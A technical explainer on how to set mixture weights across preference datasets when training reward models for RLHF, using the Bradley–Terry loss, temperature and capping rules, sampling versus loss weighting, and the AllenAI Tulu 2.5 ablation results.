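# Weighting domains and sources in reward model training mixtures

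## What a reward model learns from a mixture of comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use that number as a training signal to help turn a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant.

A reward model learns from comparisons in which a person or program has marked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training adjusts the model so that its scores agree with as many of those marks as possible. Developers usually pool several datasets of comparisons, some about everyday chat and others about code, math, safety or reasoning, and choose how much each one counts. These shares are called mixture weights, and they matter because one set of model parameters has to fit all the datasets.

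### From a comparison to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one is preferred. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that preference datasets share this structure but differ in nearly everything else, including topic, size, and who or what wrote and ranked the responses.

The reward model is usually a language model in which a linear layer replaces the layer that predicts the next word. The linear layer turns the model's internal state at each token into one number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The standard recipe keeps only the number at the last token of the response, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

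To train on pairs, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ the score of the rejected one, then

$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

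and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Training lowers the average of this loss.

If the preferred response in a pair scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17.

For mixtures, the slope of the loss matters more than its value because it determines how strongly each pair affects training. The slope with respect to the gap has size $1 - P$, which is 0.31 for the pair above, 0.69 for the same pair with the label reversed, and only 0.05 once the gap has grown to 3. Pairs that the model already ranks well therefore have little further influence on it, and a source full of easy pairs supplies less of the training gradient than its size suggests. A source's effective weight is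 the share of the training gradient it supplies.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general result for any shift that depends only on the prompt. Training on this loss therefore teaches the model to rank responses to the same prompt, but doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. For example, scores of 2.0 on a coding question and on a request for a poem don't necessarily mean equal quality.

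Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that later uses of the scores require only a correct ranking. They also give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model: each response has one true utility, each annotator perceives it with some bias, and the differences between those biases follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and response. The last assumption is less plausible for a pool of datasets. If one dataset's labels come from GPT-4 and another's from crowdworkers, the two sets of labels are likely to differ systematically, and the loss has no term for those differences.

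### Adding the sources together

Call a dataset of preference pairs collected in one way a source. With several sources, the training objective is a weighted sum of their average losses:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s} w_s \cdot \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{i \in s} \ell(z_i; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $n_s$ for the number of pairs in source $s$, $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ for the Bradley–Terry loss on pair $i$, and $w_s$ for the mixture weight of source $s$. The weights sum to one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which each pair has its own weight. The formula above is the case where all pairs from one source share a weight.

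A developer who simply concatenates the datasets still weights each source in proportion to its size. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, built a mixture of 259,851 pairs from six sources. UltraFeedback, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar contributed 60,908 pairs each (23.4%), and HelpSteer contributed 9,270 (3.6%). PRM800k, the one source they added specifically for math, contributed 6,949 (2.7%). Showing every PRM800k pair four times, or multiplying its loss by four, would raise its share to about 10%.

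Changing the source weights can reverse which answer the reward model scores higher, even when the data stay the same. Suppose two sources contain the same kind of comparison, a long answer against a short one of equal accuracy. Labellers in source A picked the long answer 80% of the time, and those in source B picked it 30% of the time. The combined loss is lowest when the model's probability of preferring the long answer equals the weighted average of the two rates. With equal weights, that average is 55%, and the long answer scores 0.20 higher. If A has four fifths of the weight, the average is 70% and the long answer leads by 0.85. If B has four fifths, the average is 40% and the short answer leads by 0.41.

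This arithmetic applies when the model cannot distinguish the two sources. Often it can, because the prompts differ in style or topic, and then it can fit both sets of labels and the weights matter less. Weights matter most where sources overlap in content and their labels conflict.

### Sources and domains

A domain is the kind of task a pair is about: chat, code, math, safety or reasoning. One source can span several domains, although many datasets have a dominant topic. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 human-labelled samples, of which 46.0% are general requests, 12.2% science and math, 21.9% code and 19.9% in languages other than English. A developer who gives this source 30% of the mixture gives its code pairs about 6.6%. Doubling the source's weight to get more code also doubles the weight of its general and multilingual pairs.

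The solution is to split sources by domain and set a weight for each domain. *RM-OPD* (2026) does this for a reward model that writes out its judgments. It assigns parts of the Skywork preference collection to particular domains, then fills each training batch with math, code and safety prompts in a 1:1:1 ratio. Sources within a domain can still be unbalanced. Of the 25,000 math pairs, 24,277 come from one mixture of problems with automatically checked answers.

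A domain label also doesn't show why the preferred responses were preferred. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code pairs scored 65.5% on the code section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, while one trained only on the science and math pairs scored 68.5%. They hypothesize that the code-trained model scored lower because the benchmark's code problems test only correctness.

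### Why developers pool at all

The most obvious reason to combine sources is coverage. HelpSteer3-Preference is broad, but its makers filtered out unsafe prompts, so a reward model can learn little from it about when to refuse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs as covering chat, safety, math and code, but it has that range because its makers assembled it from other datasets. That paper still draws on four public sources to cover conversation, math and code. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was also trained on a mixture, with 82,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and in-house generation.

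Different sources also do best on different tests. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains test comparisons across chat, reasoning and safety. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on each of four datasets separately and evaluated them on this benchmark. At every sample size tested, UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety.

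Combining preference datasets can make a reward model better or worse. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the Skywork data, on the preference data from the Tulu 3 project, and on both together. The combination had the best average score for every base model they tried. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model on all four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, it scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, while a model trained on the multilingual part alone scored 82.4%.

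Part of the difficulty is that sources differ in their annotators and responses as well as their topics. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and Wang and colleagues point out that it tends to favour its own responses and agrees with the RewardBench labels only 86.0% of the time. In their own dataset, three to five people annotated each sample, and annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. The responses in HH-RLHF come from a single family of models, while those in UltraFeedback come from 17 models of very uneven strength. Shen and colleagues found that HH-RLHF's pairs contain far more near-duplicates than UltraFeedback's.

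Shen and colleagues deliberately reversed 30% of the labels in each of their four datasets and found that the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best held-out accuracy. The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. If labellers prefer a response 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed, the observed rate is 66%, which still favours the right response. But the reward gap that best fits the data shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. Shen and colleagues also found that their models' predicted probabilities drifted toward one half as noise rose. A reward model can therefore remain fairly accurate even when many of its training labels are wrong. In a mixture, noisy labels from one source also affect how the model learns any preferences which that source shares with cleaner ones.

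### What the scores are for

The language model that a developer trains or steers with the scores is the policy. One common training method is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Ivison and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

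where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Best-of-N is simpler than PPO and doesn't train the policy. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Ivison and colleagues used N = 16. The reward model only has to choose well among responses from a fixed policy, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy, which may start to produce responses unlike any in the training pairs.

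DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with each response's score replaced by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the starting model's.

DPO uses the same pairs and form of loss as reward model training, so DPO runs give some evidence about which sources are worth including in a reward model's mixture. Ivison and colleagues trained on five datasets with both DPO and PPO. The datasets' average scores across the evaluations ranked in the same order under both methods, with UltraFeedback first and Chatbot Arena last. The two methods' results agreed less within categories. Training on Nectar, for example, gave a truthfulness score of 68.1 under DPO and only 60.1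 under PPO, so a DPO result is better evidence about a source's overall worth than about its effect on one skill.

### Three levels at which to judge a mixture

The easiest test to run uses held-out pairs, which are comparisons from the same sources that the developer kept out of training. It shows whether the model has learned the labels from each source. It is a poor way to compare two sets of mixture weights if the held-out set has the same proportions as the mixture, because changing the weights then also changes the test. Good results on held-out pairs also may not carry over to other tests. Shen and colleagues found that more training data raised held-out accuracy on all four datasets, while scores on RewardBench often stayed flat and sometimes fell.

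The second level is a benchmark's category scores, which measure the model's accuracy on separate parts of the test, such as safety or reasoning. The benchmark also averages these into one overall score. At this level, the test stays fixed while the mixture weights change, and a loss in one domain is visible even when the average rises.

The third level is the policy after training with the reward model. Developers ultimately care about this level, but training the policy takes a lot of compute. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model in roughly ten hours, and the PPO run that followed took three days on 256 specialized chips.

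A reward model's benchmark and best-of-N scores, which take less compute to obtain than training a policy, do not always predict how well the trained policy performs. Ivison and colleagues compared a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone with one trained on their six-source mixture. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 and the best-of-16 average from 56.9 to 58.3, but after PPO, the policy trained with the mixture model averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the UltraFeedback model. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal using a relative of PPO. Their multilingual reward model beat their English one on RM-Bench, 82.4% to 79.9%, but the policy trained with the English model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user prompts, while the other scored 69.8. The reward models may not account for all of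 that difference, because each policy also trained on prompts from its own reward model's data.

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models and found that the benchmark could identify weak ones, but that models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The scores predicted PPO results even less well when the reward model and the policy were built on different base models. They were also less predictive when a reward model was trained only on Skywork data and PPO used prompts from the Tulu 3 mixture, which produced a markedly worse policy. The right weights therefore depend partly on which prompts the policy will see in training, and a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts cannot measure that.

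## Setting the starting weights

Before the first training run, a developer can set the weights $w_s$ in five steps: list the sources, tag each pair by domain, count the unique prompts and pairs, choose a rule that turns the counts into shares, and choose how to apply those shares in training. The six-source mixture that Ivison and colleagues released with their Tulu 2.5 models is a good worked example because they published each source's size before and after they reduced it.

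### Listing, tagging and counting

The list should record who labelled each source and how it reached its present size. The StackExchange data in the Tulu 2.5 mixture, for instance, started at 500,000 pairs only because Ivison and colleagues randomly sampled that many from a larger public set.

Some sources already have usable domain labels. UltraFeedback records which older dataset each prompt came from, and Ivison and colleagues used that field to split UltraFeedback into subsets. For other sources, a language model can tag the prompts, as Ivison and colleagues did for the prompts they used in PPO. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model a list of 14 tags and selected prompts that it tagged as coding or math, preferring those with few other tags. They removed any prompts it tagged as unclear or multilingual, then checked a small portion by hand. The same method works for preference pairs,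 since the tags depend only on the prompt. Their list has no safety tag, so a developer who wants to set a safety weight has to add one.

The count should cover prompts as well as pairs. Four ranked responses to one prompt yield six pairs, but these give the model less information than six pairs from six different prompts. This doesn't affect PRM800k in the Tulu 2.5 mixture, because Ivison and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem.

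Counting should also come after all filtering. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a paper on pretraining, describes a mixture that was nominally half mathematics, but in which only 43.6% of the tokens that entered the loss were mathematics, because masking removed unequal amounts from the two halves. A reward model's loss counts pairs, not tokens, but a length limit that discards long responses could similarly shift the shares.

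### Four rules for the shares

Three of the common rules are cases of one formula. If source $s$ has $n_s$ pairs, its share is

$$w_s = \frac{n_s^{\alpha}}{\sum_t n_t^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each source counts in proportion to its size, as in simple concatenation. With $\alpha = 0$, all sources count equally. Values in between shrink the differences without removing them. Researchers working on multilingual models use the same formula with $\alpha = 1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature. The fourth rule is a cap, which cuts every source above some size down to that size.

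| Source | Pairs before capping | Natural ($\alpha=1$) | $\alpha=0.5$ | Cap of 60,908 | Equal ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 54.6% | 36.1% | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 19.7% | 21.7% | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 17.3% | 20.4% | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 6.7% | 12.6% | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 16.7% |
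| PRM800k | 6,949 | 0.8% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 16.7% |

Natural proportions are hard to defend here. A source's size mostly reflects how easy it was to collect, and StackExchange's 55% also depends on how many pairs Ivison and colleagues sampled. If they had kept a million, its natural share would be 71%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, its share would rise from 36% to 44%, and under the cap it wouldn't change.

A dataset's size is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better RewardBench results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on nearly every popular open preference dataset and on all of them pooled, and none beat the model trained on its own curated mixture. The curated mixture differed in data quality as well as proportions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proportions, but it does show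 that adding more pairs isn't enough.

The cap of 60,908 in the Tulu 2.5 mixture equals the size of UltraFeedback. Ivison and colleagues also used subsets of that size to compare PPO with DPO on equal amounts of data. They didn't test the cap against another rule, so we can't tell from the mixture's performance whether it was a good choice. A cap gives all the sources above it the same weight, and it raises the share of small sources only a little. PRM800k gets 2.7%, less than it would get with $\alpha = 0.5$.

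The best evidence on $\alpha$ comes from multilingual training, where the imbalance is far worse. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) calls the formula ubiquitous but warns that results vary greatly with the temperature. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on four languages, ranging in size from English (2,733 billion tokens) to Swahili (one billion). Moving from natural proportions to $\alpha = 0.2$ raised the English validation loss from 2.67 to 2.91 and cut the Swahili loss from 4.09 to 3.12. Moving further, to nearly equal shares, raised the English loss by another 0.11 and cut the Swahili loss by only 0.11. Most of the benefit to the small source came before the shares were equal, which favours a middle value. It is unclear whether the same holds for preference pairs, because a reward model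 fits one ranking rule across sources while a multilingual model learns separate vocabularies.

Recent practice for DPO data is less formal. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open language model, started from a near-uniform random sample of 100,000 examples, with prompts from the WildChat collection limited to 35%, and describes this as a strong baseline. It then removed or isolated domains to see what each contributed, and tested nine handwritten mixtures, which did better than the baseline.

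A developer who sets weights by domain can apply any of these rules to the sources within each domain. If math gets 10% of the mixture and PRM800k is the only math source, PRM800k gets the whole 10% regardless of its size, which is a problem because it has only 6,949 pairs.

### How often small sources repeat

Suppose training draws $B$ pairs in total. The average number of times each pair from source $s$ appears is

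$$\text{passes}_s = \frac{w_s B}{n_s}$$

A natural budget for the Tulu 2.5 sources is either 259,851 draws, the size of the capped mixture, or 915,756 draws, the number of pairs before capping.

| Rule | Passes over PRM800k, 259,851 draws | Passes over PRM800k, 915,756 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Cap of 60,908 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Equal | 6.2 | 22.0 |

With equal shares and the larger budget, the model would train on each PRM800k pair 22 times and each StackExchange pair about 0.3 times, an imbalance that the table of shares doesn't show. Ivison and colleagues and *Skywork-Reward-V2* both trained their reward models for one epoch (one pass over the data), so even five or six passes over one source would clearly depart from common recipes.

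The danger is overfitting, where the model memorizes which response won in each repeated pair and stops learning anything that applies to new pairs. Li and colleagues saw overfitting when they trained a translation model on 40 million English–French sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. With $\alpha$ at one third or one fifth, the model overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French, so no single stopping time suited both sources.

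They avoided this by changing the weights during training. Their schedule, called Cooldown, uses $\alpha = 0.2$ for the first half of training and natural proportions for the second. In the four-language experiment, it reached a loss of 2.94 on Swahili, lower than any fixed $\alpha$ they tried, and 2.75 on English, close to the 2.67 from natural proportions. Reward model runs are much shorter, so the schedule may help less.

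A simpler protection is to limit the number of passes over each source and let that limit determine its maximum share. With a budget of 259,851 pairs, limiting PRM800k to two passes caps its share at 5.3%. Reaching 10% would take 3.7 passes, and at that point collecting more math pairs is probably better than raising the weight again.

Repetition can also make small pilot runs misleading. If a developer tests $\alpha = 0.5$ with a tenth of the budget and the full PRM800k file, the model sees each math pair 0.16 times on average, compared with 1.6 in the real run, so the pilot can't reveal overfitting. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), on pretraining mixtures, gives this kind of difference as a reason mixture experiments don't scale, and controls for it by subsampling the data. The equivalent for a reward model is to shrink each source tenfold along with the budget.

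### Sampling more often or multiplying the loss

A developer can give PRM800k a 4.3% share by drawing its pairs more often. The alternative is to draw from all sources in natural proportions and multiply the loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\text{desired share}}{\text{natural share}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, that factor is 5.6 for PRM800k and 0.66 for StackExchange. The factors average to one over the data, so they don't change the average effective learning rate.

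Li and colleagues proved that loss weighting and sampling give the same gradient when each step uses the entire dataset. In real training, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch. A batch of 512, the size Ivison and colleagues used for their reward models, contains about four PRM800k pairs under natural proportions, and loss weighting counts each of them 5.6 times. Sampling instead puts about 22 different pairs in the batch and counts each once. Both gradient estimates are correct on average, but the one from four heavily weighted pairs varies more from batch to batch.

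In translation experiments, Li and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling also lowered the validation loss faster at every temperature they tested, although both methods reached the same loss given enough steps. They showed that the gap in variance widens as the desired shares move away from the natural ones. Their formula for this gap uses the average squared loss factor, which is 1.4 for the Tulu 2.5 sources with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 7.2 with equal shares. If all pairs had gradients of similar size, using loss weights to set equal shares would make a batch of 512 pairs about as informative as 71 equally weighted pairs.

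Small batches make loss weighting worse. At a batch size of 64, sampling in natural proportions would leave about 61% of batches without any PRM800k pairs, and the pairs that did appear would get a large weight. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used batches of 256 during development and 10,240 in its final runs, where random variation in composition hardly matters. But with batches of 10,240, one pass over the 259,851 pairs of the Tulu 2.5 mixture would give only about 25 updates. Fixing the number of pairs from each domain in every batch, as *RM-OPD* did, removes the variation at any batch size that can hold a few pairs from each domain.

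Loss weighting's one real advantage is that it doesn't repeat pairs. In one pass over all 915,756 pairs, it uses each math pair once and multiplies the loss by 5.6, whereas sampling draws each math pair 5.6 times on average. Li and colleagues found sampling more prone to overfitting for this reason. The advantage mostly disappears with a budget of 259,851 draws, because loss weighting would use only about 28% of the math pairs, while sampling would have enough draws to cover them all. Sampling is the better default for a short run. Loss weights are better for small adjustments or for sources that have already reached their limit on passes.

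### From mixture weight to effective weight

Neither method fixes a source's effective weight, because that also depends on the slope of the loss on its pairs. If $m$ is the margin, the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the slope has size $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero. To a first approximation, the effective weight of source $s$ is

$$e_s = \frac{w_s\,\bar g_s}{\sum_t w_t\,\bar g_t}$$

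where $\bar g_s$ is the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over the source's pairs.

If 80% of the pairs in a mixture come from an easy source with margins of 3 and 20% from a hard source with margins of 0.5, the factors are 0.047 and 0.378. The easy source contributes $0.8 \times 0.047 = 0.038$ and the hard one $0.2 \times 0.378 = 0.076$. The hard source therefore has about two thirds of the total influence on the model, even though it supplies only a fifth of the pairs.

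At the start of training the margins are near zero, so effective weights roughly match mixture weights. The effective weights then shift toward the pairs the model still gets wrong, which is often desirable because the model has more to learn from them. This shift also means that repeating a small source has diminishing returns. Once the model has memorized the source's pairs, their margins are large and further passes add little gradient.

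The approximation ignores the direction of the gradients, which matters most for noisy sources. Suppose labellers in one source pick the better response 70% of the time and the model has learned to predict that rate, giving a margin of 0.85. Then 70% of the pairs pull the margin up with a factor of 0.3, and 30% pull it down with a factor of 0.7. The two pulls cancel out, but the average factor is 0.42, almost as high as at the start of training. A source can therefore have a high effective weight by this formula while adding mostly noise to each step.

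It also ignores the size of the features. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the size of the gradient on a pair is $\sigma(-m)$ times a term that measures how sensitive the score gap $m$ is to the model's parameters. For the final linear layer, that term is exactly the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. For the rest of the network, the distance sets an upper bound on the term, under a smoothness assumption. Two solutions that differ by one wrong step have similar representations, so they produce a small update even when the model ranks them in the wrong order, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer are far apart and produce a large one.

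Xie and colleagues checked this on RewardBench pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, gradients grew steadily with distance, and the Reasoning category had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. In the example above, if the hard source consists of math pairs whose responses are half as far apart, its effective weight falls from two thirds to one half.

Their remedy, NormBT, weights each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. They tested it with two base models of 2 and 3 billion parameters and two training sets of 80,000 pairs each. Without any change to the mixture, reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points across the four combinations, and the overall average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The extra weight on close pairs lowered some scores. With the larger model and the Skywork data, Chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 and Safety from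 89.9 to 88.8. On RM-Bench, in a single comparison, math improved by 1.8 points while code stayed flat.

These results suggest that a mixture can underweight reasoning even when reasoning's nominal share seems large. NormBT also depends on close pairs being labeled accurately. HH-RLHF has many near-duplicate responses, and if annotators chose between some of them almost at random, the method would amplify that noise.

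A developer can log the average $\sigma(-m)$ and the average representation distance for each source during a pilot run. Both come from the forward pass, so logging them adds almost no compute. If a source has a low effective weight but the model ranks its held-out pairs well, the model has probably learned what the source offers, and the weight can stay the same. If the model ranks them poorly, the source needs a larger share or a correction like NormBT.

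### What the base model already brings

The same weights can suit one base model and not another. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the small HelpSteer2 dataset. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench performance by 3% to 14%. The base model's earlier training also mattered: a reward model built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7 on Safety, while one built on a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) scored 84.9. A developer starting from the plain model therefore has more reason to include safety pairs in the mixture.

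Ahrabian and colleagues also asked whether a base model's pretraining data could help predict how well it would perform as a reward model. Developers rarely publish what data they used, so the researchers estimated what each model had seen. They took 200,000 documents from each of five categories (GitHub, books, arXiv papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange) and computed the average log-probability that a model assigned to the first 2,048 tokens of each document. High values suggest that the model had seen similar text. Their existing regression predicted reward model performance from parameter count and four benchmark scores. Adding the average for each category cut its mean absolute error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

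These estimates describe pretraining data, not the mixture of preference pairs. They are also rough, because stronger language models tend to assign higher probability to most text, whether or not they trained on it, and Ahrabian and colleagues had the resources to score only some of their models. The method doesn't convert a high GitHub score into a weight for code pairs, but it does give a reason to repeat the pilot run whenever the base model changes, and to do so before using compute on algorithms such as the one Driss and colleagues use to learn the weights.

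## What AllenAI's Tulu 2.5 and Tulu 3 ablations found

The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) has twice published detailed ablations of preference data for Tulu, its series of openly released chat models. For Tulu 2.5, in June 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on either one source or six, then used each in PPO. For Tulu 3, later that year, a larger team compared more mixtures but trained policies on them directly with DPO. The Tulu 2.5 models build mostly on Llama 2, so their absolute scores are out of date. The Tulu 2.5 comparisons are still useful because they test the same reward models on a benchmark, in best-of-N sampling, and in policy training.

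### Fourteen datasets, one at a time

Ivison and colleagues took Tulu 2 13B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and trained it with DPO on one preference dataset at a time. UltraFeedback appears twice, once with its overall score for each response and once with the average of its scores for aspects such as helpfulness. They ran each resulting model through 11 tests in six categories. The table leaves out factuality, which no dataset changed by more than a point.

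| Dataset | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback (aspects) | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback (overall) | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
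| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Capybara | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| PRM800k | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
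| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm (human) | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best datasets mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. Labels from a strong model worked well, as did labels that average scores for several aspects of a response. HelpSteer, which also has scores for each aspect, nearly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the pairs.

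The two Chatbot Arena sets did the most harm. They come from a website where volunteers chat with two models and vote for the better one. Safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 set and to 58.1 with the 2024 set. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. But their safety score combines a test that counts toxic completions with one that checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones, so the score could also have fallen because volunteers disliked refusals.

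The 2023 set harmed only safety. If safety had stayed at 91.8, the average would have been 58.8, behind only Nectar and the two versions of UltraFeedback. A developer who drops the source because of its average also gives up a 6.6-point gain in instruction following. The harm also depended on how the preference pairs were used. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 set and used it in PPO, safety fell only to 79.4.

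A dataset's rank also depends on how much of it the developer uses. To compare PPO with DPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the large datasets to 60,908 pairs and ran DPO again. Truthfulness hardly changed for the model trained on Nectar, from 68.2 to 68.1, but with StackExchange it fell from 67.4 to 56.2, slightly below the SFT model's score, and the average across evaluations fell from 57.8 to 56.7. They chose StackExchange for their next mixture because it was one of the best performers at 500,000 pairs, but the mixture contained the smaller sample, and training on that sample alone with DPO had not improved the average.

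They also divided UltraFeedback by prompt source and by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. With 10,000 pairs in each group, pairs from strong, medium and weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Prompt source had more effect on individual skills. ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction following (50.3) but the worst safety (87.5), while Flan prompts gave the best truthfulness (62.4). Five of the six prompt sources came first or tied for first in at least one category. The prompt subsets ranged from 811 to 20,939 pairs, so size explains some of the differences, but no subset matched the full dataset's 61.0. UltraFeedback is already a mixture, and its breadth is probably one reason it is hard to improve by adding other sources.

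### Reward models trained on one source and on six

Ivison and colleagues then trained 13- and 70-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback alone and on their six-source mixture, four models in all. The next table shows each model's accuracy on every part of RewardBench, where guessing would score 50, and its average result in best-of-16 selection. The overall RewardBench score counts Prior Sets, a collection of older preference test sets, half as much as each of the other parts.

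| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets | Headline score | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 74.3 | 49.3 | 52.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 | 61.0 | 56.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 97.2 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 58.3 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 96.4 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 61.1 |
| 70B, mixture | 94.4 | 52.2 | 83.3 | 65.9 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 60.6 |

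At 13B, the mixture improved every category, including a 13-point gain in Reasoning. At 70B, the same data in the same proportions raised the headline score by only 0.3 points, because losses in Reasoning (74.8 to 65.9) and Chat Hard (60.5 to 52.2) offset a large gain in Safety (63.7 to 83.3).

Ivison and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the fall. RewardBench's reasoning questions are mostly about code, and the StackExchange pairs are noisy. A 70B model has more capacity to fit a large mixture than a 13B model, so it may have learned more of the noise. They didn't retrain the 70B model without StackExchange, so they never tested this. The hypothesis fits their finding that DPO on StackExchange lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6 with 500,000 pairs and to 42.4 with 60,908. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that a 13B reward model trained only on StackExchange produced a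 PPO policy that scored 46.4 on coding, slightly above the starting model. It also doesn't account for the 8-point fall in Chat Hard, which tests subtle differences between chat responses.

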